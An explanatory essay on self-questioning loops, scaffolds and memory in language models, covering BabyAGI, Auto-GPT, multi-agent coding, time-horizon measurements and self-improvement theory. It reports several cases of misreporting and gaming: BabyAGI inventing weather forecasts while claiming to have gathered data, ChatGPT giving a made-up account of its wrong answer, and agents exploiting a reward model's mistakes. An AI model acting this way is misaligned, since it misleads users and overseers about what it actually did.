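# Self-questioning loops in language models, and whether they produce improvement and motivated thought

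## How a model that only answers can be made to keep going

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. It runs when another program calls it, returns its output and stops. It computes nothing between calls, so it cannot keep working on a question while the user is away.

A self-questioning loop turns a model's outputs into questions, criticism or material for its later calls or further training. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern traces one root of the idea to July 2020. Users of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, found that it failed at multiplication when it had to answer at once, but could succeed if a made-up dialogue led it through the steps. Since then, people have linked several copies of a model together, prompted models to criticise their own answers, saved the outputs in files for later sessions and trained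 models on them. Some of them expect such a system to keep improving without human help, and perhaps to have interests of its own, while others expect it to repeat itself without improving.

### One call

A language model receives text as tokens, which are word fragments represented as integers. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six integers. A model will almost certainly predict "mat" next. The text a model receives on a call is its context, and its response to that context depends on its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The model is a function $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ that assigns a probability to each possible next token $x_t$, given the weights $\theta$ and all the tokens so far, $x_{<t}$. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues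 (2026) stress in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that $\theta$ stays the same throughout, however much text the model processes.

A chat looks continuous because the software keeps the transcript and sends all of it back to the model with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, calls the interface stateless for this reason. It adds that the earlier replies in a transcript need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them. Companies now also offer to store the transcript on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The model still works from the transcript, though, and according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the customer still pays for every earlier token as input each time.

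An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Many instances can share the same weights, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a single set of weights serves millions of users with different histories. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that calls it again, stores its outputs and runs its tools. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this program the harness and remarks that when a system made of both "reflects on itself", it is debatable whether the model or the harness is doing the reflecting.

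### One question, three places to keep the answer

Plant (2023), in *ChatGPT*, invented a function that he was confident the model had never seen. The function halves an even number, and multiplies an odd number by five and adds seven. Starting from 1 and applying it seven times gives 12, 6, 3, 22, 11, 62 and finally 31. When Plant asked for only the answer, ChatGPT gave 644. When he asked again and told it to show its working, it wrote out all seven steps correctly and reached 31.

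Gwern offers a toy model of why this helps. If each step is right with probability $P$, then $n$ steps in a row are all right with probability $P^n$. For Plant's seven steps, 90% per step gives 48% overall, and 99% per step gives 93%. Writing a step down makes it easier, which raises $P$, and lets the next step use the result. Newer models write such steps before they reply, as Plant noted in a 2025 update, so they would probably get this question right the first time, but it is still a useful example of how a loop works.

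Suppose first that the scaffold saves outputs only in the context. It sends the question, gets 644, appends a standing request to check the answer with full working, and calls the model again. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) write this kind of self-critique as a string that grows from Q to QA, then QAC, then QACA, where C is the criticism. After one turn, the only change is that the transcript is longer and contains 31. A new chat starts without any of that transcript.

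The criticism does not have to be sound, either. When Plant asked where the 644 had come from, he got a fluent explanation about the seventh even number in the sequence, but he judged that explanation to be entirely made up.

The context also fills up. If every turn adds $k$ tokens, the scaffold has to send about $nk$ tokens at turn $n$, and roughly $kn^2/2$ in total over $n$ turns. Providers charge less for opening text they have recently processed, but the limit on length remains. OpenAI lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, an older model. At 1,000 tokens a turn, the scaffold must cut or summarise something after 128 turns.

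Suppose the scaffold now saves a note to a file: *apply the function one written step at a time; seven steps from 1 give 31*. Tomorrow's instance begins with an empty context, the scaffold pastes in the note, and the instance can answer 31 straight away. After one turn, only a file on disk has changed, and if that file is deleted, the model answers 644 again. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare this to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and benefits from it only when they look it up.

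They back the comparison with a theorem. Take $k$ concepts that an agent has to combine in pairs, so that there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose that the frozen model gets at most a share $\bar\alpha$ of unseen pairs right, whatever stored examples it retrieves. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, the file must then hold at least a fraction

$$\frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

of all the pairs. With 100 concepts, $\bar\alpha$ at 50% and a target of 90%, that means 3,960 examples out of 4,950. A learner that takes the combining rule into its weights needs a number of examples that depends on how complicated the rule is, and not on how many pairs there are.

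The argument depends on the assumption about $\bar\alpha$, as Xu and colleagues say, and the gap disappears where a model can follow the rule from its context. Plant's function is such a case, because the rule fits on one line and a note containing that line works for every starting number. Files can also help a good deal in practice. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with fixed weights and an external memory that reached 2.6 times the success rate of a baseline whose document store never changed, and that solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The agent's notes relied on verdicts and corrections from outside the model, though, so the result is little evidence of what a model can do with only its own opinions to work from.

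The remaining place to store a result is the weights. The scaffold puts the question and the written-out solution into a training set, and a training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives that solution a slightly higher probability. Even if the context is then empty and the file is gone, the model is still slightly more likely to write out the steps and arrive at 31. One example changes the model very little, so developers collect many. The change affects every instance that runs on the new weights, whoever is using it. Training is also expensive, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives cost and complexity as the reason most deployed agents keep their weights fixed. Those agents can adapt only through their input.

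### Deciding what is worth keeping

If the scaffold had trained the model on 644, it would have made 644 more likely. Something, called the verifier, has to decide which outputs are right. For Plant's function, it could be a five-line program that computes the value. For an essay, it might be a human reader. It can also be the model itself, called again and asked whether the answer is right. A program's test result or a person's judgement counts as outside feedback because the model does not produce it.

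Majority voting lets a scaffold choose an answer without outside feedback. Say the scaffold asks Plant's question fifteen times and gets 31 nine times, 644 four times and 322 twice. It takes 31 as the right answer. Van Duijn and colleagues report that voting typically adds 10 to 20 percentage points to the accuracy of step-by-step answers on reasoning tests, because a hard problem tends to have several routes to its correct answer. Voting works better when the errors are spread across different answers. If most of the samples make the same mistake, the scaffold chooses that wrong answer.

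In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In self-play training the model also writes the questions, with one instance acting as proposer and another as solver. If a majority vote then supplies the scores, the loop is closed, meaning that no new information or judgement enters from outside the model and its scaffold.

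### The loop in a few lines

Stripped of tools and files, a self-questioning loop looks like this:

```
context = [question]
repeat:
    answer = model(context)
    add answer to context
    add "What is doubtful here? Ask it, then answer it." to context
```

*You Should Write An Agent*, a programming tutorial, builds nearly the same thing in about 15 lines of Python, except that a person types the next message. A programmer can give the loop a memory by adding one line that saves each answer to a file and another that reads the file into the context at the start. More elaborate designs, such as agents that write task lists and work through them, add more code around the same model call.

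This version has no way to end, but working systems usually do. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* defines loops as agents that repeat cycles of work "until a stop condition is met", and Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A person has normally supplied the stop condition or the goal. A run is task-free when the scaffold keeps calling the model with neither.

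With two linked instances, each one's output goes into the other's context:

```
context_A = ["Ask searching questions about this.", topic]
context_B = ["Answer as carefully as you can.", topic]
repeat:
    question = model(context_A)
    add question to context_A and context_B
    reply = model(context_B)
    add reply to context_A and context_B
```

Both calls go to the same `model`. The instances differ only in their contexts and in the random choice of tokens, so the second adds no knowledge that the weights lacked. The tutorial includes a comic example in which one context has an instruction to tell only the truth, the other has an instruction to tell only lies, and the program picks between them at random. The user asks for two plus two and gets 4, then asks whether that is certain and gets the reply that it is definitely 5.

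### Keeping going, building up, wanting something

The few lines above provide only continuation, meaning that the system keeps going until the context fills or the money runs out. They don't provide accumulation, in which later work is better because of earlier work, or motivation, in which the system selects and pursues aims of its own. People who watch a loop run for hours can easily take continuation as proof of the other two.

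A small episode from Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, shows continuation by itself. They put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island, with a scaffold that told it to continue whenever it stopped. In its seventeenth hour one agent finished a spiral galaxy made of blocks, wrote that it was resting on the edge of it, and then answered one prompt after another with a single dot. The loop was running and the transcript was growing, but nothing the agent did later could be any better for the dots. (In other hours the same agents kept notes, which is a different matter.)

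In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project that combined continuation and accumulation. Carlini wrote a `while true` loop that started a new Claude session each time the last one ended, and ran 16 such agents on one body of code. Each session began in a fresh container with no context, so it had to work out the state of the project from progress files and the code that earlier sessions had left. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that turns C source code into something a machine can run) that could build the Linux kernel.

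No single session could have produced the result from scratch, so the work must have accumulated across sessions. It also needed a lot of outside feedback. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, and when all 16 agents got stuck on the same kernel bug, he used GCC, an established compiler, to identify which files were at fault. Even so, new features kept breaking old ones towards the end.

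Carlini's compiler agents chose which problem to take up next, usually the most obvious one, but only within a task that he had written into their prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and the compiler agents were doing the first. A claim of motivation requires more than that, and a claim of intrinsic motivation requires a drive that comes from the agent's own learning or interest rather than from an external reward. This is hard to establish from the outside because every loop starts from some prompt, which may have supplied the aim. Cloos and colleagues gave their agents no task, but in most runs they included a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored.

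Researchers disagree on four points:

1. Does a model give more accurate answers when it questions its own output or consults copies of itself?
2. Does training on questions that a model made up for itself keep producing gains, or do the gains stop and reverse?
3. When the loop runs and nobody has set a task, does a model find varied things to do or settle into repetition?
4. Does activity that a model chooses for itself build skill it can use later, and is there any good sense in which that activity is motivated?

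## The view that a loop and a memory supply what the model lacks

The most hopeful position on these four points is that engineering can supply what the model lacks. A programmer can run a model in a loop, give it a file as memory and write a goal into its prompt. If that is enough, a good model is already most of a continuing agent, and the rest is fairly ordinary software.

An early form of the argument came up on internet forums, where sceptics objected that a language model can hardly learn to act because its developers choose the text it takes in. Defenders replied that this is trivial to change, since a program can pass the model's output back in as input. If the output is a command, the program can run it and pass back what the computer prints, so the model's next input depends on what it did. Defenders added that human thinking works similarly, since a person puts a thought into short-term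 memory and the next thought follows from what is there.

That is a fair description of what the context does in a loop, but it leaves out where the first thought comes from.

### A goal and a list of tasks

On 27 March 2023 the Twitter user blader (2023) asked how a model, even a future GPT-5, could become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can): "don't you still need to prompt it?" The thread's answer was to give the model a goal and put it in a loop with access to outside software. As evidence, blader quoted a post about an "AI founder" experiment. The experimenter had set an objective and told the model "your first task is to create your next task". The model then wrote, reordered and carried out its own task list, with a search engine as its only tool. Later in the thread, the proposal expands to self-prompting, tool use and "continuous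 gradient descent", which means constantly adjusting the weights and so goes well beyond a loop and a memory.

BabyAGI, the best-known program of this kind, appeared within days. According to Fortune (2023), Yohei Nakajima, an investor and not a software developer, tweeted about a prototype, and a friend came up with the name. Nakajima then decided that it would work better as a general runner of tasks than as an automatic startup founder. The version he published has 105 lines of code, and Nakajima notes in its documentation that he doesn't mean to imply that it is AGI. In outline it does this:

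```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task   = remove the first item from tasks
    result = model("Do this task", objective, earlier tasks, task)
    save result
    new    = model("Create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks  = model("Put these in order", objective, tasks + new)
```

The same model plays all three parts, and only the prompts differ. The *BabyAGI User Guide* for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such programs, shows a complete run. A person typed in the objective, "Write a weather report for SF today". The first task, "Make a todo list", is a default in the code.

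On the first turn, the model answers with a four-step list that starts with checking the day's temperature range and ends with publishing the report. The scaffold saves that text, then calls the model again to create tasks and once more to order them. Five tasks are now waiting, and the first is to gather data on the expected temperature range. On the second turn, the model writes that it has gathered the data and that the forecast is for 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Nine tasks are now waiting, including research into historical weather patterns. On the third turn, the model "checks" current conditions and writes that it is about 65 degrees with clear skies, with an expected range of 60 to 70. The run ends there because the user had set a limit of three turns, without which it would have continued forever.

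The model had no source of weather data, so it made up both forecasts. (The guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks".) The forecasts disagree because the scaffold saves the text of every result but doesn't include it in later execution calls. When it prepares a call, it retrieves up to five saved items and pastes in only the names of their tasks. On the third turn, the prompt therefore showed that a task about the expected temperature range had been done, but not what the range was. Including the results would take only a small change to the code and would probably make the two forecasts agree, but both would still be made up.

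The list also grows faster than the agent can work through it. The agent completes one task per turn, and the ordering prompt forbids the model to remove any. In this run the model added five tasks per turn, so $1 + 4n$ tasks were waiting after $n$ turns. At that rate, 201 would be waiting after fifty turns, with "Publish the weather report" still at the bottom.

Auto-GPT, a rival program, did have tools for searching the web, handling files and running code. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, it was created by Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a gaming and software company, and released on 30 March 2023. The user states a goal, and the model splits it into smaller tasks. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, reproduces one step from an agent that was supposed to build a to-do-list website. The model writes its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a command to run next, but under "criticism",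 where it is supposed to criticise the plan, it writes "None". The user types "y" to approve the command or approves several steps in advance.

### Why control and memory might strengthen each other

Psychology offers a better argument for these designs than the early demonstrations do. Executive function is the set of processes people use to direct their own thinking, such as keeping a goal in mind, noticing that a plan is failing and stopping to reconsider. Episodic memory is the recall of particular past events. A language model on its own seems to have fluent, automatic language but very little of either. In an ordinary chat, the user provides the executive function by setting the goal, judging the answer and deciding whether to try a different prompt. A scaffold can take over that work with extra calls to the model, and it can provide episodic memory by searching a store of earlier results.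 Supporters in 2023 called the combination a language model cognitive architecture and expected each part to make the other more useful.

Suppose an agent is ordering a dishwasher filter and the shop's website rejects the payment. If the scaffold searches its memory for "order a dishwasher filter", it will probably find old notes about dishwashers. If it first makes one more call to ask the model which part of the job has gone wrong, it can search for failed payments instead, and may find a note that the same card failed at another shop and a different one worked. Memory also helps with control. An agent that can look up its last ten actions can notice that they were all the same. It can also store a plan too long for its context and read it back a piece at a time, and occasional reminders of the original goal should stop it from drifting.

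BabyAGI's code left a lot of room for improvement. It uses the overall objective as its memory search query on every turn, whatever the current task, so it has almost no control over what it recalls. A scaffold also costs much less to write than a model costs to train, so individuals and small companies could work on such problems, and improving any one part should make the others more valuable.

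The weak point is that the executive steps are calls to the same model. A website can show that a payment failed, but often only the model judges whether a plan is sensible or a piece of research is complete. If it judges wrongly, the scaffold saves the error and later retrieves it as experience, so mistakes can build up in the same way as improvements. Supporters saw that the agents of 2023 got distracted and stuck in loops, and compared them to people with damage to the front of the brain. They thought fairly simple additions might help, such as asking the model whether its recent work looked repetitive.

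The design is older than language models. Sumers and colleagues trace it to Soar, a research program from the 1980s. Soar has a working memory for its current situation and goals, and long-term memories for rules, facts and past episodes. On each cycle it applies the rule that best fits the situation. If no rule applies, or several tie, it creates a subgoal to break the deadlock, much as BabyAGI writes itself a new task. Such programs fell out of fashion partly because people had to write many rules in advance and describe the world in strict logical terms. A language model can take any text as input and has learned a huge number of loose rules for continuing it, so it could fill that gap. Sumers and colleagues use this framework to sort existing agents and suggest new ones. The framework gives a reason to expect the parts to fit together, but it doesn't test whether they do.

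### The model as inner speech

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related proposal in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft in the PhilSci Archive. He treats a language model as the equivalent of the human language faculty, which is one component of a mind, and argues that people who ask whether the model can reason or be conscious are looking at the wrong thing. He suggests that the model could do for an artificial agent what silent self-talk does for a person.

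He thinks a model by itself can't be an agent, partly because it has absorbed the writing of millions of people with different views and so has no single perspective. It also lacks memories that carry over between chats, stable senses, lasting desires, an imagination for trying out unfamiliar possibilities, emotional reactions, and the ability to keep a long plan coherent. If a user insults a chatbot, it may answer angrily, but once the user deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains.

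Buckner takes his account of self-talk from an old dispute in developmental psychology. Young children often talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation that children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later continued silently. For example, the rhymes that teach children to tie their shoes keep the steps in order and direct attention to the right loop at the right time. Some experimental evidence supports Vygotsky. Adults who have to keep repeating irrelevant sentences get worse at finding their bearings when they must combine the geometry of a space with other cues.

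Google's Inner Monologue robot shows how this might work in a machine. One program describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and the scaffold adds both reports to the language model's context. When a person asks the robot to put all the blocks into bowls of a different colour, the model writes out which block should go where, proposes the first move, receives a report on the result and proposes the next. In another test, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system that this was why it had failed. The model then proposed finding a lighter block. Nobody had written this intermediate goal in advance, but it depended on outside feedback and served a task that a person had set.

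Buckner also cites Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that has a model write several possible next steps, score them and search among them. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of these puzzles unaided and 74% with the scaffold. The weights were the same both times, so this is strong evidence that a surrounding program can greatly improve a model's performance, at least on puzzles where the model can rule out a step early because the numbers have become too big or too small.

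Buckner discusses several limits to the comparison with people. Some people report almost no inner speech. They do worse on rhyming and verbal memory, but about as well as others at switching between tasks, so talking to oneself can't be the only way to think. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman also trained models to produce rows of meaningless dots before answering. With the dots, the models scored 94 to 100% on two artificial datasets that they couldn't solve without them. The extra tokens seem to allow hidden computation. If so, the reasoning in a loop may not always happen in its words, which is awkward for a design in which other components read those words and act on them. Buckner leaves open whether those components would understand the words well enough, or would need further parts to judge and control what the model produces.

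### Why the agents of 2023 stalled

Auto-GPT collected 44,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub in seven days. Two weeks after its release, Xiao wrote that it was far from a practical tool. Users reported on Twitter that it had been stuck in a loop all night. Xiao blamed the short list of available commands and the model, which was poor at breaking a problem into pieces those commands could handle.

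Auto-GPT was also expensive. Xiao estimated that each step filled GPT-4's context of 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 tokens of prompt at 3 cents per thousand and 1,600 tokens of output at 6 cents per thousand. That makes 28.8 cents a step, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. Auto-GPT couldn't save a successful chain of steps as a procedure and run it again with different inputs, so a user who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe had to pay the same amount again for a Thanksgiving one. It did have a searchable memory, but Xiao considered it overbuilt because a plain search through 10,000 saved items took under a second, while a single call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

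Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, gave a similar diagnosis. It said the agents had trouble knowing when to reconsider their approach, and could invent a step and then get stuck on it because they got little outside feedback. Users started a new agent for each job and then discarded it, so the agents learned nothing from earlier attempts. Later designs addressed some of these problems. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves the small programs that worked and combines them in new plans.

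Gwern's toy model, in which every step has to succeed, suggests how far the models themselves were from being good enough. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes 50 in a row only 36% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it has to get about 99.8% of its steps right. These estimates are too pessimistic if the agent can detect and repair its mistakes, and too optimistic if its mistakes lead to more mistakes, as they did in the weather report.

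Better models made a large difference here, which counts against the strong form of the view. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) argues that companies had to go beyond next-token prediction to get reliable agents, and credits reinforcement learning with making later agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 possible. That training changed the models' weights. The loop and the memory already existed in 2023, but the model couldn't yet use them well.

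### How far the loops have come

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, which would make it eight times as long after a year. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues use longer and more open-ended tasks and conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

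A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the loop ran. A model with a horizon of eight hours might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a human eight hours. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the more recent gains, on longer tasks, look better than the early ones.

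Those gains are greatest where a program can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. This matters for a loop that writes its own next task, because deciding what is worth doing next requires the same kind of judgement.

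In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle far shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of task that models could do in OpenAI's real work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than projections from METR's chart implied. He argues that real work is messier than the tidy tasks benchmarks favour, which a program can mark.

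Anthropic's models help to build their successors, which sounds like a self-improvement loop. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. But people at the company told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

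Keeping an assistant on all the time takes only one more piece of ordinary software, a timer. Every half hour, say, the timer starts the scaffold, which pastes saved notes and a standing instruction ("check the inbox and deal with anything urgent") into a fresh context and calls the model. The assistant's continuity consists of the notes and the timer. At Xiao's 2023 price for a full context, 48 calls a day would cost nearly $14, even if the assistant did nothing useful.

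Groups of agents add another source of new input, since each agent receives text it didn't write, as Carlini's compiler agents did. In an earlier experiment at Stanford, 25 agents built on ChatGPT lived in a simulated town. Each had a paragraph describing its job and relationships, a private memory, and the ability to talk to the others. Buckner gives their Valentine's Day party as an example of goals that arose spontaneously from social contact. The agents spread the news and organised themselves to attend, but the researchers had written the wish to hold a party into one agent's starting description.

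### Whose goal it is

As with the party, people chose the goals in the other examples (the weather report, the coloured bowls, the C compiler and METR's tasks), and the agents chose steps towards them. These examples show that a loop can produce long and sometimes very useful work, but they are weak evidence that it can produce an agent with aims of its own.

Buckner describes one system that comes closer. Colas and collaborators built an agent that describes what it has just achieved, combines past achievements into new goals and writes its own test for whether it has met them. In a text-based kitchen it set itself goals such as using all three types of potato in one dish. Researchers had still decided that it should invent goals, and had built the kitchen. (Cloos and colleagues didn't set their island agents even that task.)

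A defender of the view can reply that people get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and nobody thinks this makes them less motivated. Buckner agrees that people get many goals this way, but points out that children also make up goals out of curiosity or boredom and try them out. Amayuelas and colleagues require still more, listing five conditions that a system must meet to count as curious.

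BabyAGI had no way to make such a change. Its scaffold pastes the objective into all three prompts on every turn, so if the model had written on the third turn that San Francisco's fog was a more interesting subject, the next prompt would still have given the weather report as the objective. A programmer could let the model overwrite the objective by changing a few lines of code, and could then see what the model wrote and whether it kept to the new objective for more than a turn or two.

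## The case for unlimited self-teaching and the case for a ceiling

The agents described so far improved mostly because people trained better models to run inside them. In principle, a model could do some of this training itself by writing questions, answering them, marking the answers and training on those it marked as right. Some researchers think such a loop could keep improving the model for as long as it has computing power. Others think it can only bring out abilities the model already partly has, after which the gains stop.

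### Socratic learning

Schaul (2024), of Google DeepMind, makes the optimistic case in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper with no experiments. He starts from a closed system, which takes in nothing from the world once it is running. An agent inside the system changes as it learns, while an observer outside measures how well the agent does but can't pass the verdict back in. If the observer cares about good medical advice, for example, the agent never finds out what the observer thought of its advice. It gets only a score from a stand-in, such as a critic or a reward function built into the system at the start.

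Schaul's "closed" system can still contain a program that checks proofs, which is a source of outside feedback. He rules out only new observations of the world. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement even more broadly, to include any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it relies on teacher models or separate verifiers. Two researchers can therefore both report self-improvement and mean different things.

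Schaul concentrates on language because a model's output can serve directly as its next input, whereas a robot, which sends out motor commands and takes in camera images, needs a world in between. He calls it recursive self-improvement when an agent learns from its own outputs in this direct way, and Socratic learning when the shared medium is language. Language also covers both concrete and very abstract matters, and people can build new languages inside it, as they did with mathematical notation and programming languages. He asks the reader to imagine Socrates and his pupils, and then their successors, talking undisturbed for thousands of years, and to consider what they would know by now. (One would guess that their mathematics would be excellent and their medicine poor, since no amount of talk reveals which mould kills bacteria.)

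He claims that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

- **Feedback.** The stand-in's scores must carry enough information to learn from and must stay in line with what the observer wants. Learning can correct the agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't correct the feedback.
- **Coverage.** The agent produces its own training data, so it can drift into a narrow range and stay there. Good feedback doesn't prevent this. A critic may rank every good answer above every bad one and still be useless if the agent never happens to write a good one.
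- **Capacity and resources.** The agent needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul argues that simple reinforcement learning has tended to work once people scaled it up, so he treats this as a temporary obstacle and sets it aside.

Put this way, the claim is close to true by definition. If the feedback is always right, the agent tries everything relevant and computing is unlimited, it's hard to see what could stop the agent from improving. Because the argument assumes unlimited computing, it also can't establish that any particular improvement is achievable with limited computing. The interesting question is whether a real system could meet the feedback and coverage conditions.

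Schaul's example is a system for proving theorems. It contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas (smaller results that help prove larger ones). The agent gets one point for each theorem or conjecture in the collection that it proves. It can also make up lemmas, prove them and save them for later. Over time it may get better at breaking theorems into reusable pieces, and so prove more of the collection. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture connected with prime numbers, and stops the system when one appears.

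Results could plausibly accumulate this way, since later proofs rest on earlier lemmas. But mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, as Schaul points out, because a program can check a proof in a way it can't check medical advice.

### How games are supposed to supply the feedback

For other subjects, Schaul proposes language games, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Schaul's version, a language game is a set of rules, written as code, under which one or more players exchange text and each gets a numerical score at the end. In a negotiation game, for example, two instances have to divide some books, hats and balls, and each has a private list of what the items are worth to it. They talk until they agree, and the scaffold adds up the value of what each one got. The scores don't depend on either instance's opinion of how well it negotiated.

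Playing a game like this gives the closed system the two things it needs, unlimited new text and a score that shows which text was better. Having several players should also help with coverage, because each has to deal with strategies the others come up with.

A model that only practised dividing hats would become very good at that one task, so Schaul wants a large number of narrow games. A reliable score is much easier to write for one narrow game than for good use of language in general. A "meta-critic" would decide which games are worth playing. It wouldn't have to judge individual sentences, and it could wait until the agent had played a game for a while and then drop the game if it was doing harm. The agent might eventually choose its own games and write new ones, first by varying old games and later from scratch.

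Schaul grants that keeping a stream of self-generated text from narrowing may be very hard. He also says that no current way of training language models has good enough feedback for Socratic learning. Next-word prediction rewards imitation of existing text, which isn't quite what users want, and gives no guidance beyond that text. Human preferences track what people want, but collecting them brings in outside input, so the system is no longer closed. Developers can train a reward model on past preferences and keep it inside the system, but the agent can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the reward model becomes less reliable as the agent's answers move away from the examples it was trained on. In practice, Schaul would want people to check the process continually and step in.

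### A loop that writes short stories

An older and simpler argument points the other way. harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a loop with four steps:

1. The model writes prompts for short stories.
2. It writes stories in response to those prompts.
3. A training program trains it on the stories, perhaps after selecting the good ones.
4. The process repeats.

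Without selection, harsimony expects little improvement. The new stories are about as good as the old ones, so training on them mostly makes the model more specialized in short stories, perhaps at the expense of its other abilities. If a filter picks out the good stories, the model can improve, as long as it writes them often enough. The gains should speed up at first, because a better model writes more good stories for the filter to choose from.

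The gains then level off when the filter can no longer tell good outputs from better ones. Suppose it can tell a clumsy story from a competent one but not a competent one from a brilliant one. Once every story is competent, the filter chooses among them at random, so another round of training doesn't improve them. If people do the filtering, the limit is their ability to tell really good stories apart. *Bootstrapping Language Models* opens with a warning that its author is pretty uncertain of these conclusions, and it contains no experiment.

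Gwern replied in a comment that we should ask where the new information comes from, rather than focus on the filter. French nouns have largely arbitrary genders, so a model that didn't learn a noun's gender in training can't derive it by reasoning. Even so, OpenAI got a small version of GPT-3 to translate French much better by training it on a larger version's translations, which were too simple to teach it much French. Gwern thinks the small model already had the ability but didn't reliably identify the task, and the training fixed that. He thinks the same happens when a model samples 20 answers and trains on the most common one. The training strengthens a good tendency the model already had, but this works only once.

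### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They start from an apparent contradiction between theory and experiment. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a model can't create information about the world by processing its own outputs, but experiments had found that models improve when trained on those outputs. They propose that the model already contains "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to extract.

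For example, suppose a model has ten possible answers that begin with "The", each with a probability of 6%, and one that begins with "Because", with a probability of 36%. Other answers that begin with "Because" make up the remaining 4%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "The", because 60% is more than 40%, and ends up with one of the 6% answers, even though the 36% answer is the most likely overall. The scaffold can find that answer by sampling ten complete answers, which will include it about 99% of the time, and comparing their probabilities. Training the model to give that answer straight away removes the need to sample next time.

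Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. Write $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r_{\text{self}}$ for a score that depends only on that model. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives, at least approximately, the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

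The score could be the model's own rating of the answer or some measure of its confidence. Most of the theory uses the simplest choice, $r_{\text{self}} = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, which rewards the answers the model was already most likely to give. With that score, reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to the original has an exact solution. It raises each answer's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to one, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original. If the model is split 60 to 40 between two answers, $\beta = 1$ moves it to about 69 to 31, and $\beta = 1/2$ to about 77 to 23. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one.

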